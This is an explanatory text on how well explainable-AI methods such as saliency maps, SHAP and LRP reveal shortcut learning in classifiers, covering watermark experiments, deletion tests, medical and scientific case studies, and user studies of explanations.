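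Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME, LRP and several other methods gave substantial importance to the top right corner. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating informative from uninformative pixels, LIME's averaged maps reached only about 0.6. PatternNet, which uses correlations in the training data, came close to 1. But the classifiers did use the top right corner, so LIME's maps were not necessarily wrong about which pixels the classifiers used. Testing whether maps show what a model has learned requires several models that have learned different things about the same feature.

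### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, set up such a comparison with the horse classifier in mind. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the "confounded" version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the "balanced" version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

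The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

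The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, since they did best where the watermark pointed to the right answer and much worse where it didn't point to any answer. The balanced networks did equally well in all cases.

If heat maps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should stand out far more for the confounded networks. To check this, Clark and colleagues put the watermark on every test picture and computed its relative importance:

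RIW = (average size of the scores inside the watermark) / (average size of the scores in the whole image)

An RIW of 2 means that a watermark pixel got twice as much importance as the average pixel. These are the averages for watermarked pictures of cats and dogs together:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks that never saw a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
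| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution is an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. An edge detector, which does not use any network, gave the watermark a score of 1.7.

The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the network's training group (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, but mostly because those networks gave the watermark the most importance. The 2% to 3% somewhat understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without watermarks. The averages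 in the table don't have this problem, and they also show only a small difference between the confounded and balanced groups, except perhaps for LRP-αβ.

A developer who saw the watermark highlighted would suspect a shortcut in both the confounded and the balanced networks, but only the confounded networks had one.

The maps may be less wrong than this suggests. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared, so the watermark affected their output, and a faithful map should show that. The maps for the balanced networks are harder to defend, because those networks' performance didn't depend on the watermark. The networks may still have used its pixels, for instance to subtract it from the fur underneath. In that case the positive and negative scores might largely cancel out, but Clark and colleagues discarded the signs before averaging. Signed scores might separate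 the confounded networks from the balanced ones better, since signs changed so readily in the randomization tests, but these results don't show whether they would.

### Why brightness matters

Computers usually store black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coding reversed, which changes the numbers but not the picture. The networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance, as the edge detector did.

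The baseline probably explains most of the reversal. Integrated Gradients compares each pixel with a baseline value, which is zero by default, and a pixel close to zero gets a score close to zero however much the network relies on it. A pale watermark is far from zero in the usual coding, where zero is black, but close to zero in the reversed coding, where zero is white. A person looking for shortcuts would therefore find the watermark with the usual coding and miss it with the reversed one.

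In a second experiment, the misleading feature was the lightness of the whole image. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, then darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the label. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. Only Deconvolution behaved as hoped, giving the channel extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, and only for networks that had learned to use lightness.

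The study's title says that salience "drives" explanations, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. The networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and all of one general type. The five methods didn't include LIME or Grad-CAM, and ran with default settings. Tuning might have helped, but Clark and colleagues argue that it requires known right answers, which real users don't have. They also didn't control the rest of each image, so the animal may sometimes have scored higher than the watermark. In the horse case, LRP did give different maps for two models given the same photographs, although those models were of quite different kinds.

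### Finding a shortcut that nobody mentioned

Clark and colleagues knew what to look for, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't. Ordinary accuracy figures won't help. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They counted a model as relying on this added signal if putting it in other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as "normal" if it did so less than 10% of the time.

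For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. When a model relied on the tag and the X-ray contained it, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and Guided Backpropagation 0.81. But the maps also resembled the ideal when a normal model was given the same X-rays, with scores of 0.46 and 0.61. These false alarms are consistent with the later results with cats and dogs. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

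The harder test used X-rays without the tag, since someone who doesn't know about the tag may never choose an X-ray that contains it. On these images, the Integrated Gradients maps of normal and tag-reliant models differed, with a similarity of 0.35, which the study's scale classes as weak. But a developer with only one model has no second map for comparison, and a heat map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

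*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows how highlighting features can mislead. A model learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, although the mistake came from the missing patch. Tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images revealed the patch.

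The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted signal and nobody had warned them, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw explanations gave it a median of 3, so the explanations lowered their confidence but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among people who knew about possible signals, only the group using TCAV gave a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names, such as "tag". It also raised fewer false alarms, but it can only test for concepts someone has thought of.

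Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply, proposes a way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut and concludes that some may. Pooling explanations over many cases also helps, as it did with the aeroplane padding. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the moments of each recording that mattered most to a sound classifier, had AI models describe them in words, and looked for recurring descriptions. This reliably exposed planted shortcuts, including one where a model recognised applause by the accompanying laughter.

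*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first looks for candidate cues and then checks examples where a cue is present but the true label isn't the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier still predicts the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent, the method tests the cue further on altered texts. These procedures use explanations or cues to identify possible problems, which people or further tests then confirm or rule out.

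### Deletion tests

Most researchers have no planted feature to look for, so they test faithfulness by deletion. They replace the highest-scoring features with a baseline, one at a time, and measure how the output changes. The faster the output falls, the more faithful they consider the explanation. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the highest-scoring features first.

In the two-feature credit model from the earlier sections, deleting the refused applicant's short history first lowers the default probability from 28.9% to 3.2%, and then deleting the inquiries lowers it to 1.8%. In the opposite order, the probability falls from 28.9% to 8.3% and then to 1.8%. The average height of the curve is 9.3% when the history is deleted first and 11.8% when the inquiries are. Lower is better for deletion, so an explanation that ranks the history first, as SHAP did, scores better.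 For insertion, where higher is better, the history-first ranking gets 11.8%. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives 2.5 points for history first and −2.5 for inquiries first.

In deletion tests on images, the result depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of six attribution methods changed with this replacement, called the baseline. A photograph full of grey holes is also unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the deleted pixels mattered. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found maps that did well on deletion even though they located the relevant objects poorly. Deleting pixels in the maps' grid-like patterns seems to have disrupted the picture wherever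 the patterns fell.

One remedy is to delete the features from the training data too and train a new model, so that inputs with missing features are no longer unfamiliar to it. In this test, known as ROAR, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). But retraining does not solve the suppressor problem. A model retrained without the suppressor is still less accurate, so an explanation that highlights the suppressor passes this test too.

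Researchers can also optimise explanations to score well on the test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a network can produce the same output for a partly deleted picture as for the whole one, but through different internal steps. A map optimised for the test may therefore identify pixels that are sufficient for the output without showing how the network arrived at it. Haufe and colleagues note that faithfulness metrics rank methods differently, so a developer can also pick the metric that favours their own method.

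### What agreement between methods proves

Explanation methods often disagree, which makes it hard to use them to check one another when no single test settles whether an explanation is right. Krishna and colleagues (2024) compared six methods on four datasets, and Sarpong and Commey report that the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation.

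Some of this disagreement is harmless. Gradients and SHAP measure different things, so their numbers need not match. Sarpong and Commey advise calling a difference a real disagreement only after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) explains that correlated features and interactions can also cause disagreement between methods that agree on simpler data. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how even a single method's attributions can change with the way the software covers up parts of an image, in this case satellite radar images used to detect floods.

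Changing the model can affect an explanation as much as changing the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions, especially when one was linear and the other was built from decision trees. Both attributions may be faithful, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But the "main reasons" a bank gives a refused borrower could then depend on which type of model it chose.

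Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that explanations deserve trust only if they recur across methods. They borrow the idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, the answer is unlikely to come from any one weakness. But they add a second condition, because methods may agree for the wrong reasons. Let X(f) and X̂(f) be the explanations that two methods give of a model f, and let d be the distance between two explanations in a common format. Then:

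- for the same model f, d(X(f), X̂(f)) must be small
- for clearly different models f and f′, d(X(f), X̂(f′)) must be large

Each method must also, on its own, give similar explanations of similar models and different explanations of different models. The paper is purely conceptual and leaves the thresholds to be set by the context. Schuster and Boge cite the randomization tests as a case where methods failed to give different explanations of different models.

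Agreement between methods was also misleading for the cat and dog networks. All five methods highlighted the watermark, which would have reassured anyone examining a single network, but they also highlighted it for networks that had learned quite different things. The methods weren't independent, either. Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε both roughly multiply the input by the gradient, and Gradient SHAP is closely related, so agreement among these three is little more evidence than a result from one of them. Reversing the colour coding ended the agreement, which suggests that it had depended partly on the watermark being both bright and sharp-edged.

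Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten relies on its watermark, and that each method highlights the watermark in 95% of those models and in 20% of the others. Suppose also that all five methods highlight the watermark in a particular model. If the methods make their mistakes independently, the probability that the model relies on the watermark rises from 10% to 99.6%. If they always make the same mistakes, five methods provide no more evidence than one, and the probability rises only to 35%. If instead they highlight every bright watermark regardless of what the model has learned, the probability stays at 10%.

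The second condition would detect this problem, but it requires a second model to compare against. A developer with only one model can create another by randomizing its weights or retraining it on balanced data. Changing the images is often easier, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. In the cat and dog experiment, switching from confounded to balanced test images lowered the AUROC of the confounded networks by 0.13 and did not change that of the balanced networks. This difference was barely visible in the heat maps.

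## Case reports from medicine and science

Unlike researchers who plant a watermark, doctors and scientists who use explanations in their work usually don't know what a correct explanation should show, so they need another way to confirm what an explanation suggests. In the published cases, they have used edited images, new calculations and laboratory tests, but in some cases they have not checked the explanation.

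### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between these sources would therefore separate the two groups perfectly.

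The first sign of a problem came from new data rather than from an explanation, when the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked two less worrying possible causes. Simpler models generalised no better, so the size of the network was not the cause. The gap also remained when they counted as positive only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

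Saliency maps then suggested what the shortcuts might be. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, which label the patient's left or right side, or arrows drawn on the image. The researchers also trained generative networks to make a negative X-ray look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed markers too.

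DeGrave and colleagues tested this suspicion by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker from the positive image and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

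DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their evidence partly supports this. The drop in performance showed that something was wrong, but the researchers learned what to edit from the maps. The maps also pointed to the patient's position, a shortcut that tests at new hospitals could miss because it worked in the Spanish data too. But the maps would have been weak evidence without the edits. And the researchers already had a reason to suspect the markers, since an earlier study had found that a pneumonia model used text on X-rays.

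Some shortcuts, such as an image's sharpness or contrast, have no location for a heat map to highlight. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers searched the data for shortcuts, using networks that each respond to one kind. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 images from the others, the data contain that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. Heat maps would probably have missed the shortcuts in COVIDx, as they missed a blurred background in the controlled tests. But the method shows only that a shortcut is available, so someone still has to test whether a particular model uses it.

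### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

A doctor who sees a heat map is more likely to check whether it covers the disease than to edit the image. One comparison measured how often the maps pass that check. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and three other radiologists outlined them separately as a human benchmark. Researchers then scored the benchmark radiologists and seven saliency methods against the first two radiologists' outlines. They used two measures:

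- **Overlap:** the area that both outlines cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.
- **Hit rate:** how often the single most important point lies inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best among the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 24.0% lower than the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so they did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists', which suggests experts don't agree very closely on where to draw the outlines.

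The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the hardest to interpret. The networks detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's most important point lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The networks may have recognised these patients by something else in the picture, or Grad-CAM may have put the importance in the wrong place, and the comparison can't distinguish these possibilities. Painting out the device and running the network again would be a better test of whether the network relied on it.

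*MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 paper on chest X-ray classification, makes a similar objection to scoring maps by how well they match radiologists' outlines. A radiologist marks an enlarged heart by outlining all of it, but a network may need only the edges, so a map that faithfully highlights the edges would get a low score. If a network detects fractures from the laterality markers, a map that highlights the bones will look right to a radiologist even though the network didn't rely on them.

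Another study of chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, tested how well maps identified the parts of an image that affect the network's prediction. The researchers kept only the parts each map ranked highest and recorded the prediction as they kept more of the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 of a random mask, while Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.735. The researchers advise caution about the test, partly because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused. That is a weak reason, since a focused map may only look more plausible. A stronger reason is that a mostly blank X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, a problem shared by all deletion tests.

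The two studies used different images and networks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, a hospital that chose Grad-CAM because it agreed best with radiologists would have learned little about its faithfulness.

### Shapley values and the rules of cancer trials

Cancer trials have eligibility criteria that exclude many patients, for example because of a laboratory result. Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, investigated which of these criteria matter. Their program, Trial Pathfinder, imitated completed lung-cancer trials using the health records of 61,094 patients. For any set of criteria, it selected the patients who met them and calculated the hazard ratio for survival, which compares the rate of death under the new treatment with the rate under the comparison treatment. A ratio below 1 favours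 the new treatment.

The program then gave each criterion a Shapley value, which is the change in the hazard ratio when that criterion is added, averaged over every order in which the criteria can be added. In the study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise, Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with near-zero Shapley values "had no effect on the hazard ratio".

This doesn't follow, because an average can be zero when its parts cancel. Suppose a trial has two criteria, A and B, with these invented results:

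| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| A only | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.65 |

Adding A first raises the ratio by 0.05, and adding it after B lowers the ratio by 0.05, so its Shapley value is zero. But dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria raises the ratio from 0.65 to 0.70, so the treatment's measured benefit shrinks. Someone deciding whether to drop A needs only the last two rows. The Shapley value also includes the first two, which describe trials nobody is planning.

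Liu and colleagues' conclusion may still be right, because they also recalculated the hazard ratio with the looser criteria. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the number of eligible patients doubled and the ratio fell by 0.05. Later researchers, in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, interpreted the original results as showing that the ratio varied little between combinations of criteria. If so, there were no large effects to cancel, but it took the recalculation to show this.

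The recalculation still relies on health records, which may not predict what would happen in a real trial. In *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, researchers applied a modified version of the method to nine trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In all nine, the new treatment had slowed the disease, with hazard ratios between 0.37 and 0.79. When the researchers imitated the trials with records from Flatiron Health, a US cancer database, five of the nine ratios came out above 1, as if the new treatment were worse. For the CASTOR trial, the ratio rose from 0.39 to 1.08. The margins of error were wide, since some of the imitated trials had little more than a hundred patients. But a method that can't reproduce a treatment's known benefit is a poor guide to how that benefit depends on the eligibility rules.

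A second database sometimes led to a different decision about the same criterion in the same trial. Missing records may also make criteria look unimportant. Between 13% and 34% of the Flatiron patients lacked the result of a given laboratory test, and the researchers counted them as eligible to avoid losing too much of their sample. A criterion based on that test cannot exclude these patients, so it will seem to have less effect than it would in a trial that tests everyone.

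### A new class of antibiotics

A 2024 *Nature* study by Felix Wong, James Collins and their colleagues is a well-known success of explainable AI in science, and it included laboratory tests. The team searched for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, including drug-resistant strains (MRSA). They trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, on laboratory results for 39,312 compounds. According to *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, the networks then predicted antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells for 12,076,365 other compounds.

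For each molecule with good scores, a search algorithm cut away parts to find a smaller piece that the network still rated as active by itself. The team called this piece a rationale and treated molecules that shared a rationale as a possible class of antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the active ones were concentrated in these classes. One class worked against MRSA and reduced infections in mice.

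The network's scores had already cut the search from 12 million compounds to a manageable number. The rationales provided a way to group the promising molecules and a guess about which part of each one mattered, which chemists can use to decide which related molecules to make next. But the rationales couldn't show how the compounds kill bacteria, because the training data recorded only whether a compound was active or toxic.

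Laboratory experiments established that the compounds worked and provided evidence of how. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds destroy the proton motive force, a gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need to produce energy, without substantially damaging human cell membranes. They remain candidates, and Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) report in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that around 90% of candidates in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials.

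### From the model to the phenomenon

Suppose that two chemical groups, A and B, always occur together in the molecules a network is ever given, and that only B damages bacteria. A network that relies on A will predict perfectly which molecules kill bacteria, and a faithful explanation will correctly show that it relies on A. But a chemist who concludes that A kills bacteria will be wrong. To discover this error, someone has to make and test a molecule that contains A but not B.

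Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this gap is always there. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. But even a reliable model with a faithful explanation may not work the same way as the phenomenon it predicts, so the two together don't justify a claim about how the phenomenon is structured. Oh and Jin argue that this is true even if the model and the explanation are perfect. They allow that an explanation can suggest hypotheses, which then need outside evidence.

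The argument depends on what "reliable" means. If the network also had to be right about new molecules that contain only one of the groups, it could no longer ignore B. A model that stays right under interventions on its inputs has captured what the outcome depends on, which on Woodward's account is the core of an explanation. But scientists normally establish reliability on held-out data from the same source, which doesn't test interventions. Even a model that passed the stricter test could reach the right answer through steps that have no counterpart in a bacterium, so Oh and Jin would still be right about explanations that describe those steps.

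In an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) argues for post-hoc methods by comparing them with human experts, who often make good decisions but explain them with reasons they construct afterwards. We trust these experts because of their record, and Oh thinks post-hoc methods can earn trust in a similar way. Scientists use an explanation to form a hypothesis about the phenomenon and test it, and the result helps them choose and refine the explanation method. The explanation may be approximate if its users state its limits, a condition Oh calls bounded factivity.

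Oh's defence excludes methods that do no better than random attribution. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, at least for predicting how a small change to an input affects the output. A scientist relying on this defence would therefore first have to show that the chosen method works for the task.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, similarly argue from the philosophy of science that XAI can help scientists understand real phenomena as part of a research process, though its outputs are not usually explanations by themselves. They think scientists should make these outputs testable, like any other scientific explanation. In one of their examples, researchers in particle physics wanted to know whether a network had learned to compute certain physical quantities. Adding the quantities to the training data hardly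 improved the network's performance, but removing all information about them ruined it. The network must therefore have been extracting them from the raw measurements.

The physicists learned which information the network needed, but not how the network processed it. They could interpret the result because established theory already connects those quantities to the particles. No such theory exists for a new antibiotic, so researchers have to establish the connection by experiment.

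The earlier defence and the later criticism are closer than their titles suggest, since both make the conclusion depend on a test outside the model. The remaining dispute is over how much credit the explanation deserves when the test succeeds, which depends on whether scientists would have tested the same hypothesis without it. One could measure this by giving some laboratories only the network's scores and others the scores with rationales, then counting the useful compounds each group finds.

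### Accuracy without an explanation

Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify a decision about a current patient. In their view, the best reason to look for causal explanations is to improve care for future patients. Doctors have often used treatments they didn't fully understand, and they relied on aspirin before they knew exactly how it worked. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, similarly suggests that it may be reasonable to give up understanding for better performance in many medical AI systems, unlike in decisions where procedural justice is at stake.

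Pierce and colleagues also mention scurvy, which citrus fruit prevented long before anyone knew why. Boge and Mosig use the same history to argue the opposite. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons in 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper, or replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes made the remedy much less effective. Nobody could explain these failures until the identification of vitamin C in 1933.

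The COVID-19 networks failed in a similar way. They were accurate on X-rays from the original sources but much less accurate in Spain. The argument from accuracy therefore holds only if someone has measured the system's accuracy in the hospital where doctors use it, and keeps measuring it as patients and equipment change. It is then a strong argument, because a doctor deciding about one patient gains more from knowing how often the system is right about similar patients than from an untested heat map.

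Pierce and colleagues insist that the accuracy figure must also refer to a clearly defined condition. They cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. Most of the models were described as following the same international standard, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, the standard's best predictor of how patients fare. Even "patient weight" could mean measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor who doesn't know which definition a model uses can't tell what treatment its warning calls for, however accurate the model is. Feature scores wouldn't tell the doctor the definition, because they show only which inputs raised the output.

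Adding an explanation to an accurate system can also do harm. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that poor explanations can lead to wrong decisions, expose private information or create an illusion of accountability. For example, the SHAP software usually estimates its scores from random samples, so running it twice on the same case can produce two different sets of important features. They also report that even data scientists with experience in causal inference confuse what causes a model's output with what causes the real-world outcome. The seventeen researchers draw on their own experience and illustrate the problems with short examples from credit scoring. They explain how harm could arise but don't measure how often it does.

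### Which cases get published

The COVID-19 study shows that saliency maps can lead researchers to real shortcuts, as they did in the horse watermark case, and the antibiotic study shows that rationales can be part of a successful search. Neither study can show how often explanations help, because that requires knowing how many times people tried them and learned nothing or something false.

Cases in which a heat map reveals no problem are much less likely to reach a journal. A developer who studies heat maps for a week and finds nothing unusual has little to publish. If a map highlights the lungs but the model really relies on markers, the hospital may trust the model and never discover the mistake. Critics also select striking cases, since a dramatic failure makes a better paper than a heat map that was roughly right. The published record could therefore exaggerate both the successes and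 the failures. The comparison with radiologists is less prone to this bias because it reported results for all ten findings, including those where the maps did better.

Papers that retell a case can also overstate or misreport the evidence. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* concludes from the successful laboratory tests that deep-learning models "are explainable", although finding active compounds mainly confirms the network's predictions. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* states that the looser trial criteria raised the hazard ratio by 0.05, when they lowered it. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, credits Trial Pathfinder with relaxing criteria "without sacrificing patient safety or statistical robustness", but this conclusion about how patients would fare in a trial is drawn from simulations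 with health records.

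## Experiments with human users

Experiments give a less selective picture than published cases, because researchers decide in advance who sees an explanation and count the failures along with the successes. Such experiments used to be scarce. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 62 articles in which 97% stressed that explanations serve users' needs, but 41% did not test their explanations on users.

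The experiments measure how well people feel they understand a model, whether they can predict its output for new cases, and whether they make better decisions with its help. A loan officer could feel sure of understanding the credit model, be wrong about which applicants it will reject, and still make good decisions by following its advice. Researchers often use "understanding" loosely for more than one of these measures. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 papers, introduces a tool to rate how precisely each study defined and measured the mental processes it reported on.

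### The feeling of understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one works, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

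Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it isn't just general overconfidence. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, adds that scientists may not differ much from laypeople.

One suggested cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to pair it with a phone and has no interest in radio waves. Another suggested cause is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A list of important features could easily have this effect, because it names the inputs to a prediction without showing how the model combines them.

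Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who use SHAP. Participants played private lenders on a lending website. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet. A cell was red if its entry raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue if it lowered the risk. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load more requests or make up their own.

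Forty people, mostly students and graduates, took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers with university degrees took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding several times, from 1 (able to name the features) to 7 (knowing how much each value counts and how the features interact). These are the average ratings:

| When participants gave the rating | With a moderator | Online |
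|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question prediction test, the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their rating.

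These figures show that people were overconfident, but not that SHAP was the main cause. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and seeing the SHAP scores raised that by only 0.42. Writing an explanation had been enough to lower ratings in the original experiments, but it made little difference online. The large drop came when participants saw their poor results, and a bad mark would probably lower most people's opinion of their own understanding. Everyone who took the test had already seen SHAP scores, so the study doesn't show whether the scores helped people predict.

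Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how they went wrong. They tended to generalise from one unusual case. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, had also played a part. Another decided that credit history worked independently of the other features, then found a borrower who didn't fit. Some assumed that each extra dependent must push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged the strength of the interactions, which SHAP scores don't show.

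### Predicting the model's output

The most direct way to test whether someone understands a model is to ask them to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did this with 1,150 people and six kinds of heat map. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answer and a heat map, then predicted its answer for seven new images without a map. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map that merely revealed the model's answer would otherwise let participants score perfectly.

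There were three tasks. In one, a model separated huskies from wolves by looking at the background instead of the animal. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the last, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the dogs and foxes, the researchers chose images so that the model was wrong half the time, which meant that people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted the model correctly this often:

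| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| A heat map made without the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

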